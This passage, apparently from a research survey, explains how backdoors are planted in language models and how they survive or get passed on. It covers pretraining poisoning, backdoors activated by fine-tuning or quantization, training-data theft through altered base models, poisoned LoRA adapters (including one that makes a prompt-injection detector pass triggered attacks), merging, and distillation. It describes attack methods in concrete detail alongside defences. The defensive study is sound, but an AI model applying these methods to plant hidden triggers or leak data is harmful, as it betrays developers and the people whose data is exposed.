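The researchers also tried poisoning the data with fake conversations, as Zhang and colleagues did. They call these conversations "demonstrations" and use "declarations" for prose that presents the link between trigger and payload as a fact. For the hotel's backdoor, a demonstration would show a guest writing "greetings from the north pier" and an assistant promising a refund. A declaration might be a forum post explaining that hotels give a full refund to anyone who uses the phrase.

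Demonstrations worked far less well than declarations. In the largest model, the ordinary-string backdoor ended at 3.2% over 32 tries with demonstrations and 92.7% with declarations. On single tries, it ended at 0.1% and 50.9%, respectively. With the rare string, demonstrations ended at zero.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggests that clean SFT can overwrite a backdoor taught through fake conversations because SFT data also consists of conversations. The data contains tens of thousands of examples in which a user asks for something and the agent answers with the right command, and these compete directly with the fake ones. They don't contradict a statement about what should happen at a certain file path, so the model can retain that statement as knowledge and use it to choose a command, even in a chat layout that the attacker never saw.

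The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. The attacker wrote the demonstrations in 32 public layouts, none of which was the agent's, and they produced almost no payloads at any stage. They may therefore never have carried over to the agent's chat layout, in which case SFT had little to erase. The declarations also came in 50 writing styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety could explain part of the difference. Fake conversations can also leave a lasting backdoor. Zhang and colleagues used them to plant their gibberish backdoor, and wrote them in layouts that their finished models did not use.

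### Planting early and planting late

Backdoors that an attacker fine-tunes into a finished model often fade under clean supervised fine-tuning. In Zhan and colleagues' coding agents, the attack success rate fell to between 7% and 20%. It fell even further in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Souly and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They then continued fine-tuning on harmless instructions, and the rate was near zero after 100,000 clean examples.

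The largest agent with the ordinary-string trigger did much better, reaching 49% after SFT when measured on single tries, as the coding agents were. Its SFT also had more updates, roughly 11,000 compared with 3,000.

A backdoor planted during pretraining would plausibly last longer than one planted later, because few of the documents that teach it resemble the developer's clean data. The trigger and payload appear in many kinds of document while the model is learning everything else. An attacker who plants a backdoor after pretraining uses a narrower set of examples, which the developer's clean examples may closely resemble.

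But timing alone does not explain the results. The rare-string backdoor ended at 1.8% on single tries, lower than in any of the coding agents. The form of the poison also differed. Zhan and colleagues planted their backdoor with examples of the agent's behaviour, and the nearest equivalent in pretraining, the demonstrations, ended at 0.1% or less. An attacker limited to demonstrations might therefore do better by planting the backdoor late, especially if they know the agent's chat layout. Some late backdoors also survived SFT almost intact, including those of Boisvert and colleagues. To isolate the effect of timing, researchers could plant the same declarations in one model during pretraining and in a clean copy afterwards, then give both the same SFT. None of these papers reports that comparison.

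Planting a backdoor early has a clearer advantage in preserving the model's abilities. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model averaged 58.3%. After the full pipeline, the poisoned models also did about as well as the clean model on command-line tasks. By contrast, the largest coding agent lost most of its ability when the attacker fine-tuned it. An outsider who poisons pretraining data leaves nearly all of the publisher's training unchanged.

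### What small models can show about large ones

In the agent experiment, the final 32-try rate for the ordinary string rose with model size, from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7%. Three runs at 1.7 billion parameters that differed only in random seed ended between 24.4% and 83.5%. But every run of the largest model had a higher rate than every run of the middle one, so the trend is probably real for this trigger and this amount of poison. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training. Larger models may also learn more from SFT about turning what they know into commands.

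All three models saw the same 100 billion tokens and the same amount of poison. In practice, larger models usually train on more text, while an outsider can write only a limited number of documents. The paper includes a few single runs closer to that situation, with 50,000 declarations for the rare-string trigger and more training text for larger models. The final 32-try rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the smallest, middle and largest models. With only one run at each size, these results don't show that larger models are safer, but they also don't support the claim that larger models are more vulnerable.

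The smallest doses of poison also had much less effect here than in Souly and colleagues' experiments. With 250 documents, the payload never appeared after clean training in any of five runs at various sizes. With 2,500 documents, the largest model produced it at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of rare-string prompts, and in 0.07% of single tries. It never did so without the trigger. Planting a specific command that survives the agent's training seems to take far more poison than planting gibberish.

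Other findings on model size are mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to prompt leaking but saw no clear pattern for their other attacks. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect after clean SFT. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. At the highest dose, models of every size preferred the chosen company 19 to 21 percentage points more often. After clean SFT, the smallest model kept about 40% of that increase and the largest about 14%.

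The poison that Graf and colleagues wrote without speaker labels left no effect in their largest model after SFT. This need not conflict with the success of declarations, because the text still consisted of questions and answers and did not state a rule. Their bias also has no trigger, so ordinary chat data may be able to correct it but not a response to a secret phrase. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about backdoors, though it shows that the effects of poison don't always last longer in larger models.

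The largest commercial models are orders of magnitude bigger than any of these, and they train on trillions of tokens. Many publishers also add a stage between pretraining and SFT that gives extra weight to high-quality text, and *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lists the effect of this stage on poison as unknown. Few organisations outside the large publishers could afford to test this at full scale. Zhang and colleagues propose that publishers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own pretraining runs and measure which ones still work at the end.

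## Attacks set off by the user's own fine-tuning

In the attacks described so far, the attacker hopes the backdoor will survive the developer's clean training. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2026) instead used that training to trigger the attack. They built models that behave normally at release and begin to misbehave once someone fine-tunes them on harmless data. Related attacks alter the base model so that the developer's training data is easier to steal from the fine-tuned model.

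### Anticipating training that the attacker cannot see

The attacker starts from a clean model and adjusts its weights so that the released model answers like the clean one but produces the payload after a developer fine-tunes it. The attacker doesn't know what data the developer will use, so they simulate the fine-tuning. At each adjustment, the attacker copies the current model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on public data, and measures how far the copy is from producing the payload. The attacker then discards the copy and changes the current model so that the next fine-tuned copy will come closer.

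Suppose the original has weights θ and the simulated fine-tuning changes them by d, so the copy has weights θ + d. Changing θ also changes d, because the simulated training then starts from different weights, and calculating that effect exactly takes a lot of computation. Gloaguen and colleagues treat d as fixed. Any change to θ then shifts the copy's weights by the same amount, so the attacker can apply the gradient measured on the copy directly to the original. This shortcut comes from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that adapt quickly to new tasks.

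A real developer's fine-tuning will change the weights by something other than d. To cover more possible changes, the attacker also trains the model to produce the payload when random noise is added to its weights. In tests with an advertising payload, the ASR after real fine-tuning was 7% to 15% with simulation alone, 12% to 40% with simulation and noise, and 0.2% with noise alone.

Most of these attacks have no trigger in the input, so the ASR here is the share of ordinary test prompts that produce the payload.

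### Where the attack works and where it fails

Gloaguen and colleagues tried three payloads: mentioning "McDonald" in unrelated answers, complying with harmful requests, and refusing ordinary requests with a flimsy excuse. The developer then trained all the weights on one of four public datasets. The table shows the ASR in per cent and, in brackets, the figure for a clean model after the same training.

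| Payload | Model | Before | General instructions | Coding | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.1 (0.1) | 11.3 (0.0) | 27.5 (0.0) | 48.3 (0.0) |
| Advertising | Phi-2 | 0.3 (0.0) | 0.6 (0.0) | 47.2 (0.0) | 65.3 (0.0) | 43.8 (0.0) |
| Harmful compliance | Llama 3.2, 1B | 14.2 (13.9) | 51.5 (10.6) | 82.8 (32.6) | 93.0 (19.8) | 73.6 (8.8) |
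| Harmful compliance | Llama 3.2, 3B | 3.1 (4.4) | 55.5 (11.0) | 89.9 (42.7) | 94.7 (24.2) | 92.1 (22.5) |
| Needless refusal | Llama 3.2, 1B | 1.8 (2.8) | 2.0 (4.0) | 0.7 (0.4) | 25.2 (3.1) | – |
| Needless refusal | Phi-2 | 4.6 (2.6) | 6.0 (5.6) | 8.7 (0.5) | 21.7 (6.3) | – |

Comparison with a clean model matters most for harmful compliance, because ordinary fine-tuning also weakens a model's refusals. After fine-tuning on coding data, the clean 3-billion-parameter model complied with 42.7% of harmful requests, so the attack added about 47 percentage points. It added about 70 after fine-tuning on mathematics or medical questions.

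The advertising and refusal attacks both failed when the developer trained on general instructions. That dataset consists of everyday requests with straightforward answers, the opposite of the behavior either attack is meant to produce. Training on it does much less to make a model refuse harmful requests, which is probably why compliance with them still rose.

Guessing the developer's data correctly did not help the attacker. When the simulation used the same dataset as the developer, the advertising rate was only 2.1% for medical questions, 1.1% for mathematics and 0.5% for coding. P-Trojan, by contrast, worked best when the developer's data resembled the attacker's. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that the attacker does not need to know the developer's data in advance. The compliance results are weaker evidence for this, because the data used to keep those models harmless at release came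 partly from the same coding, mathematics and medical datasets.

Their measurements suggest that the attack depends on the developer's training choices, although they describe it as robust to them. With the advertising payload in the 1-billion-parameter model, full fine-tuning on medical questions gave an average ASR of 43.6%. This fell to 0.6% when the step size was doubled, 4.8% when it was cut to a fifth, 0.4% with plain gradient descent in place of an Adam-type optimiser, and 31.1% with training five times as long. With LoRA the ASR was 8.8%, so a hotel that trained a LoRA adapter would probably have avoided the advertisements. The successful settings were close to the defaults of a popular training library, so many developers might use them, and an attacker who publishes on a hub needs to affect only some of its users.

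The attack usually makes the model less capable. The 3-billion-parameter Llama prepared for harmful compliance solved 42.7% of a set of coding problems, against 56.7% for the original. An attacker can compensate by making the model better at a speciality. In one test, a compromised model scored 48% on a benchmark in Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 42%. After the developer trained the compromised model on medical questions, 92.3% of its answers contained advertising.

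### Larger models and agents

Every adjustment requires a simulated training run, which limited Gloaguen and colleagues to models with at most 3 billion parameters. In *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents*, Lee, Patil and colleagues (2026) reproduced the compliance attack on models with up to 7 billion. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, harmful compliance rose from 3% to 92.5% in a Qwen2.5 model, from 0% to 61.5% in a Qwen3 model and from 0% to 82.5% in OLMo 3, the largest of the three. A clean copy of the Qwen3 model reached 9.5%. The behaviour persisted through further training, and harmful compliance in the compromised Qwen3 model was 64.5% after a second round on medical questions and 73% after a third on code.

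Lee and colleagues also adapted the attack to agents. For each situation, the attacker specifies a safe action for the released model and a harmful one for the fine-tuned model, such as sending the user's private information to a third party. An 8-billion-parameter agent took the harmful action in 0.3% of tests at release and in 97.3% after fine-tuning on ordinary tool calls. The tests covered cybercrime, disinformation and fraud, and the same fine-tuning triggered harmful actions in all three categories.

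The same agent's rate of harmful actions rose from 26% to 83% on a separate benchmark that the attacker had not used. This suggests the behaviour spreads to unfamiliar tools, but the agent was not very safe on that benchmark to begin with. The main comparison also does not include a clean agent fine-tuned on the same tool calls, so ordinary side effects of fine-tuning could account for part of the rise.

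### Base models built to leak training data

Two papers from 2024 showed that an altered base model can expose the data a developer trains it on. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) built "data traps", which copy a training example into the weights. A trap is a ReLU unit that stays off for nearly every input. When an example x switches it on, one step of gradient descent changes the unit's weights by −ηgx and its bias by −ηg, where η is the learning rate and g is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output. Dividing the first change by the second gives x. If the weights change by (−2, −7) and the bias by −10, the example was (0.2, 0.7).

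Later examples would blur this record if they switched the unit on again. The attacker therefore makes g large and positive, so that the step that records the example also pushes the unit's output below zero for later inputs, which preserves the record. This works only if the model misclassifies the captured example, which is likely when there are many classes.

Feng and Tramèr recovered some questions almost perfectly from the training data of a BERT classifier. But the traps lowered the classifier's accuracy, and the results come only from runs in which it remained usable. The attack also assumes that the developer trains all the weights. The attacker must read the final weights to recover text, so they can't recover it from a product offered only over the internet.

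Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, describe an attack with a more modest aim, in which the attacker only needs to query the product and see its confidence scores. The attacker already has a record, such as a patient's notes, and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. Before releasing a language model, the attacker makes it memorise the records of interest. Fine-tuning then reinforces the model's memory of the records that are in the developer's data, while its memory of the others fades, so the two groups become easier to tell apart.

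In a test with personal details, the attacker identified 87.4% of the records in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. With a clean base model, the attacker identified 4.9%. The model had only 125 million parameters, and each record appeared ten times, which made the records easier to memorise.

### Asking the finished product for its training queries

In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) recovered whole training queries through ordinary chat, without having them beforehand. The publisher trains the base model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating a user query that begins with a given word and appears in the model's training data. The released model can repeat only the publisher's queries until a developer fine-tunes it. The same instruction then makes it repeat the developer's queries. In the hotel's case, these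 are guests' emails, including any names, dates and complaints.

Each training example is a query followed by a response, and the attack depends on whether the developer computes the loss on the response alone or on the query as well. If the loss includes the query, the model also learns to generate the guests' emails, although the hotel only needs it to write replies. After several passes over the training data, the model has memorised many of the emails.

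Customers normally can't access this memory because the product writes only the assistant's side of the conversation. The backdoor makes it accessible by training the model to write, as the assistant, what it has learned to expect from a user. Zhang and colleagues tested this for queries starting with "Please". They measured the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match, between the model's answers to the secret instruction and the queries it had learned. It was 0.61 for a clean model and 0.11 for a backdoored one.

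The experiments used a version of TRL, a Hugging Face library, that included queries in the loss by default. Excluding the queries, which is called masking, reduced the average match between the backdoored model's outputs and real queries from 29.8% to 5.2%. A clean model trained without masking scored 13.4%. The match score is twice the length of the shared opening divided by the combined length of the two texts, so an invented question can score above zero if it starts with the same words as a real one. Counting words, "Do you have rooms for tonight" scores 46% against "Do you have parking for a van". The 5.2% may therefore reflect little or no stolen text.

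Masking leaves the responses in the loss, so it might not stop a backdoor designed to extract responses. Zhang and colleagues leave that attack to future work. They consider queries the more valuable part of a dataset, since anyone who has them can get new responses from a strong model.

The tests used four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and two datasets of 5,000 examples. In settings the paper calls practical, where the attacker guesses the opening words from public data, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the queries word for word. It recovered 94.9% from the largest model when the attacker knew all the opening words and how many queries began with each.

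The practical setting somewhat favored the attacker. One of the developer's two datasets, Dolly, was also one of the three sources for the attacker's list of opening words. The 30 most common opening words from the other two sources would still have covered 63.6% of the queries in Dolly and 44.3% of the queries in the developer's other dataset, which was about finance. The attacker also collected 2,000 outputs per opening word, or 100,000 for a list of 50 words, and a developer who monitored traffic might notice that many. In a smaller test, which seems to have used the real opening words, 15,000 outputs from a 7-billion-parameter model recovered 39.6% of the queries, compared with 5.0% from a clean model.

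The average match rose from 10.5% after one pass over the data to 62.9% after ten. After one or two passes, it was lower than for a clean model after five passes, so a developer who goes through the data once gives away much less. Using LoRA or adding safety examples barely affected the theft.

Differentially private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise, cut the average match from 50.9% to about 1%, but it also cut accuracy on math problems from 14% to less than 5%. The protection held even at very weak privacy settings, whereas Feng and Tramèr found weak settings unsafe when the base model is untrusted. The results are compatible because an attacker needs much less information to tell whether a developer used a particular record than to recover its text.

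### Testing before and after fine-tuning

A safety test of the released model can easily miss behaviour that fine-tuning activates, because the attacker has trained the model to pass. At release, the compromised 3-billion-parameter Llama complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the clean one. Developers can repeat the tests after fine-tuning, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that the behaviour appears within a few hundred fine-tuning steps. But the tests have to cover more than the developer's own task. The hotel would notice a burger advertisement in its drafts, but it has no reason to send its model harmful requests. Even if it did and the model complied, the staff might blame the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning.

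A quicker check is to disturb the released weights. Adding enough random noise to the 1-billion-parameter model raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 99.1%, and rounding its weights to 4 bits raised it to 91.8%. Rounding to 8 bits had no effect. The larger disturbances also exposed a version that the attacker had prepared without noise, which suggests that the model was harmless only when its weights were very close to the released ones. Some attacks are designed so that compression activates the payload, as in *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026).

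These checks could still miss a payload that needs both fine-tuning and a trigger. In another experiment, Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a model to advertise only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contained the word "sudo". Before fine-tuning, the advertising rate was 0.1% even with the keyword. After fine-tuning on code, it was 68.1% with the keyword and 0.1% without it. To find this payload by ordinary testing, a developer would have to try the right keyword on the fine-tuned model.

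Checking a product's answers is even less useful against data theft, because its users get normal, harmless replies. The theft harms the developer and the people whose messages are in the training data. The backdoored models also scored about as well as clean ones on general benchmarks.

A developer could instead ask the model to repeat its training queries and check whether it reproduces unusually many. When the secret instruction was in plain English, a paraphrase of it recovered 26.7% of the queries, compared with 4.6% from a clean model. But when Zhang and colleagues used a nonsense phrase instead, the plain-English request recovered only 6.2%, while the phrase itself recovered 35.9%. A developer who masks the queries during training does not need to find the phrase.

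## Inheritance through adapters, merges, compression and distillation

In most of the experiments so far, the developer trained a base model further and used the result. Developers also make many derivatives by attaching LoRA adapters that other people trained, averaging several models into one, rounding the weights so that a model fits on a smaller computer, or training a new model to imitate an old one. The first three methods keep the released weights, at least approximately, but imitation discards them, so a backdoor can pass only through the old model's outputs.

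### Adapters

A LoRA adapter adds the product of two small matrices, AB, to a weight matrix W that stays fixed. Training an adapter on clean data can therefore counteract a backdoor in W but not erase it. In the airline test by Boisvert and colleagues, the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

An adapter can also add a backdoor to a clean base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained an adapter that turns a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model into a detector of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. Lelle added 25 injections to 546 clean examples. Each injection began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and was labeled "benign". The finished detector classified every triggered injection as benign and about 96% of ordinary prompts correctly. The trigger had no effect with ten poisoned examples. The detector had only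 two possible answers, so a more complex payload might need more poisoned examples.

Users often load several adapters at once, for example one for mathematics and one for coding. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, combined two adapters by adding their matrices:

(A₁ + A₂)(B₁ + B₂) = A₁B₁ + A₂B₂ + A₁B₂ + A₂B₁

If adapter 1 has the backdoor, the sum still contains all of A₁B₁. The mixed products, A₁B₂ and A₂B₁, were never trained and can disturb both adapters. An infected mathematics adapter made Llama 2 mention Amazon in 92.5% of its answers about OpenAI, and in 80% after the researchers added a clean coding adapter. When the coding adapter was infected instead, the rate fell from 85% to 55%. All of these rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 questions per test, so the smaller drop is around five answers.

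The backdoors also worked, though less reliably, on Llama-2-chat, a model the adapters were not trained for. The infected mathematics adapter inserted Amazon 60% of the time there, and the coding adapter 15%.

An attacker can use the same arithmetic to infect many adapters without further training. In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a backdoor adapter and merged it into adapters made for other purposes. On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a plain merge gave an average ASR of 55% across adapters for commonsense questions. The backdoor depended on the adapter's feed-forward parts, which modify the layers that process each token separately. Removing those parts cut the ASR from 100% to zero. When the researchers trained a backdoor adapter with only the feed-forward parts, the ASR after merging was 96%, and accuracy on the questions fell only from 87.5% to 84.8%. The score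 of coding adapters fell further, from 43.7% to 34.9%.

In a re-run by Li and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 98% to 99% of harmful requests before such a merge and 9% to 10% after it.

Backdoors added to other people's adapters can be conspicuous to users because they may also trigger on ordinary inputs. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, added backdoors to six public adapters without their original training data. In the main tests, on four of the adapters, simple merging gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 21% to 64%. A merge that protected the units most important to ordinary behaviour raised the ASR to between 67% and 82%, but the false triggering rate was 7% for one adapter, 18% for another and about 34% for the other two.

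### Merging

Merging combines the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same base. If θ is the base and Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning made in model *i*, the usual formula is

merged weights = θ + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ

The coefficients λ are typically 0.3, or 1/*n* for a plain average. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested how this scaling affects a backdoor in one of several merged image classifiers. Existing attacks that worked well in a single model had an ASR below 20% after merging, because a small coefficient shrinks the change that carries the backdoor.

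A backdoor can vanish abruptly as the coefficient falls. Suppose the payload's raw score is 4 points below the best alternative's in the clean base and 6 points above it in the backdoored model, and that the score changes in proportion to the coefficient. Averaging with one clean model halves this 10-point change, so the payload's score is still 1 point above the alternative's and the payload still appears. Averaging with two clean models cuts the change to a third, which puts the payload's score about 0.7 points below, and a model that always picks its most likely output never produces it. Real networks are not this linear, but the example shows how ASR can drop from 100% to zero.

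The BadMerging attack plants a backdoor that works at any merging coefficient, the weight given to the backdoored model in the merge. During training, the attacker blends the internal features of the clean and backdoored models in different proportions and trains the backdoored model to produce the payload for every blend. With a very small coefficient, the merged model is almost the clean base, so the attacker also designs the trigger image to cause errors even with the clean weights. The attack success rate after merging was above 90%.

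Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Merge Hijacking*, found the same contrast in language models. They merged three fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B, one of which answered "merging" whenever the input contained "MG". An ordinary backdoor's ASR fell from 100% to zero under all four merging methods they tried, while their own attack kept an ASR of 92% to 100%. To build it, they trained a backdoored model and a clean one on the same tasks and subtracted their weights to isolate the backdoor. They then sparsified the difference, doubled it and added it to the base model. The released model did as well on its advertised task as a clean one.

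Amplifying a backdoor's weights can also ruin the model. Yuan and colleagues tested *LoBAM* (2024), an earlier attack that does this. At the setting where the backdoor survived merging, the released model scored zero on its own task, so nobody would have chosen to merge it. The BadMerging attack had an attack success rate of zero in their test even before merging, so that result doesn't show whether merging dilutes a backdoor.

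*Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed cleaning a suspect model by averaging it with other models. For BERT models that classified film reviews, averaging a backdoored model with one clean model cut the ASR of a rare-word trigger from 100% to 59%. Averaging six models, five of them with different backdoors, cut it to 12.7%, close to the 8.6% of a clean model. Averaging diluted each backdoor because only one of the models contained it.

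Merging would not dilute a backdoor in the shared base in this way, because the base weights θ enter the formula at full strength whatever the coefficients are. If the hotel chain averaged its model with two other hotels' fine-tunes of the same backdoored release, averaging would shrink the changes from each hotel's training, including any that had weakened the backdoor. The backdoor would fade only to the extent that the three rounds of training had weakened it in similar ways. None of these merging experiments started from a backdoored base, so this prediction is untested.

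In some attacks, the misbehaviour appears only after models are merged. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier method in which several harmless-looking models form a backdoored one when merged, but the attacker must control every model in the merge. The 2026 paper examines whether a single seemingly safe model could produce the same result when merged with models the attacker doesn't control.

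### Compression

Quantization, a common form of compression, rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that it takes 8 or 4 bits to store instead of 16 or 32. The rounding is meant to preserve the model's behaviour, so a backdoor that favours its target output by a large margin should survive much as ordinary skills do. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors in image classifiers kept an attack success rate (ASR) above 90% at both 8 and 4 bits, even in a case where 4-bit rounding badly damaged ordinary accuracy. Only one of five detection methods found the backdoors at full precision, and it missed them after 8-bit rounding.

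An attacker can also use the rounding in quantization to activate a payload. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Egashira and colleagues started with a malicious model and worked out the range within which each full-precision weight would round to the same value. They then trained the malicious behaviour away while keeping every weight within its range. For example, if the permitted values are 0.1 apart, any weight between 0.25 and 0.35 rounds to 0.3. Training can therefore move a malicious weight from 0.28 to 0.34 without changing its rounded value. The full-precision model is then harmless, but a user who quantizes it gets the malicious model back.

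*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) and *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) applied this idea to networks that predate today's language models. The second paper also covered pruning, which deletes the less important weights. An attacker targeting pruning has to guess how much the user will prune, or train for several possible amounts at once.

*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors missed by checks at full precision became active after compression. Their persistence varied between rounding methods, even at the same bit-width, which makes the attack less predictable. Changing how the attack treated the embeddings and the output layer made the backdoor more persistent in one translation model, NLLB, but had only a weak effect in another, M2M100. Rounding can also activate a payload that the attacker intended to be activated by fine-tuning, as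 it did with the advertisements of Gloaguen and colleagues.

Whether a derivative inherits the attack can depend on whether the developer fine-tunes or rounds the weights first. If a developer fine-tunes all the weights before rounding, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3, and enough changes like this could break the attack. Many developers save memory by rounding the base first and training an adapter on top, which would activate the payload before training began. All four adapters in the main tests by Chen and colleagues were listed with 4-bit or 8-bit weights, which suggests that this order is not unusual.

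### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, usually to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers or, if the teacher's weights are open, from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. De Muri, Vero and colleagues tested distillation from probabilities in *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025).

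In the first experiment, the teachers for distillation were six Llama 2 models with backdoors from earlier research that made them comply with harmful requests. The teachers' attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93%, but no student's exceeded 6%, and the trigger raised a student's rate of harmful answers by at most three percentage points. The triggers were rare or absent in the distillation data, so the students were hardly ever trained on the teachers' responses to them.

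De Muri and colleagues then built triggers from three words that are common separately but rarely occur together. Suppose the payload's score is normally 5 below the normal answer's, and each word raises it by 2. With one of the words in the prompt, the payload's probability is about 5%, so the teacher almost always answers normally. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities still learns how much each word raises the score. If it adds these effects when all three words appear, the payload's score is 1 above the normal answer's and its probability is 73%.

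The measurements fit this explanation. When the researchers removed every example containing a trigger word, then gradually restored them, the backdoor transferred more strongly with each increase. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the words. The hotel's emails would provide such examples if the attacker had trained the teacher to react slightly to "greetings", "north" and "pier" separately.

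The attack's success depended heavily on guessing which data the developer would use. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama was distilled into a 3-billion-parameter one using a general instruction dataset that the attacker had anticipated, the student's attack success rate (ASR) was 23.9%. The highest ASR in those tests was 59.9%, on recorded chatbot conversations, after the attacker had prepared for three datasets. These results are close to a worst case, because De Muri and colleagues used the best method of choosing trigger words for each dataset.

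The table shows other pairs of models and a second payload, which is to answer in French. Each cell gives the student's ASR, then its false triggering rate, both in per cent.

| Teacher and student | Harmful compliance | Answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 3B | 63.3 / 45.3 | 49.7 / 1.7 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 7B | 25.3 / 5.1 | 62.8 / 1.9 |
| Llama 2, 7B to Mistral, 7B | 20.7 / 21.1 | 68.6 / 3.3 |

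The French backdoor is the clearer test of inheritance. The Mistral student complied with harmful requests equally often with and without the trigger, so it had lost some of its safety training but had not inherited that backdoor. It did inherit the French one, although its base model came from a different company. Students trained only on written answers would probably inherit less, because the answers rarely contain the payload and don't show the small increases in its probability.

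### Traits passed through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first showed this in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a procedure in which a teacher instructed to love cats continues number sequences, and a student fine-tuned on those sequences becomes more likely to express a love of cats. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model.

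A first-order calculation suggests why a shared base matters. Suppose a fine-tuned teacher has weights θ + τ, where τ is small, and the student starts at θ. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jτ. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJτ, where η is the step size. The inner product of that change with τ is η‖Jτ‖², which cannot be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to τ, whatever the prompts are about. With a different base, τ is no longer the difference between the two models' weights.

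This applies to τ as a whole, not separately to the part that holds a backdoor. If the prompts never contain the trigger, that part may hardly affect the teacher's outputs, so the student has little to copy. The six older backdoors barely passed from one Llama 2 model to another, so a close relationship between teacher and student was not enough to transfer them reliably.

Later work has mostly studied preferences that are always active. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains the effect through a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a model's internal activity, which the student learns to reproduce. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students often pick up related traits as well. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), each student taught the next, and a trait that reached the first student faded only slowly along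 the chain. The paper also cites an argument that the whole effect is an artefact of LoRA training, and a finding that traits pass less strongly from fine-tuned teachers than from teachers that were only given an instruction. A backdoored base model is more like a fine-tuned teacher than an instructed one.

### How well the evidence supports each route

The evidence for inheritance is strongest for adapters. The backdoored base weights stay in the final model, and tests on language models have found that backdoors persist fully after clean LoRA training. Backdoored adapters on clean bases are also well documented, but in those cases the backdoor comes from the adapter, not the base.

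Rounding ranks second. The case that a backdoor survives it is almost as direct as for the first, but the persistence figures above come from image classifiers. Attacks that are activated by rounding need a suitable rounding method and can fail if the developer changes the weights before rounding.

Merging is third because the experiments don't test the most important case for a shared base, in which every input model descends from the same backdoored release. They show that an ordinary backdoor in one input model often disappears, while a purpose-built one survives. The formula predicts that a backdoor is more likely to survive when all the input models inherit it.

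Distillation ranks fourth because ordinary backdoors mostly failed to pass to the student, and those that did required the attacker to anticipate the student's training data. Subliminal learning ranks last because none of the work described here shows a trigger and its payload passing through unrelated data.

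## Public demonstrations and tests of released models

Security researchers have also planted backdoors in popular open-weight models to show how easy it is. They generally don't go on to fine-tune those models on clean data, so they don't measure whether a fine-tuned model would inherit the backdoor. The earlier experiments still help in guessing which of these backdoors would carry over.

### Altered copies of known models

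In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an older open-weight model, to give a false answer about the first person on the Moon. It uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name resembling the original publisher's and called the demonstration PoisonGPT. Mada writes in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* that the copy looked just like the real model. The payload was that one false answer, and asking about the first person on the Moon was enough to trigger it.

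*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct with changes only in its first layer. The attack changes how the model processes its system prompt, the standing instructions from its operator. BadSeek's developer wrote pairs of system prompts, one ordinary and one with an added instruction to insert a backdoor, and recorded the internal vectors that the original first layer produced for the malicious prompt in each pair. The developer then trained the layer to produce those vectors from the ordinary prompt. The unchanged later layers respond as if the operator had asked for the backdoor.

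BadSeek's backdoor took fewer than 100 system prompts and 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train. The model adds a malicious script to web pages that it writes, and in a second example it classifies every email from the attacker's domain as safe. The developer put the weights on Hugging Face but does not report fine-tuning them further. The backdoor might survive fine-tuning because it is in an early layer, and Li, Song and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's early layers least. But BadSeek adds the script without a rare trigger, so a developer who fine-tuned it on clean web pages would be directly training it not to add the script.

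### Adapters for under $100

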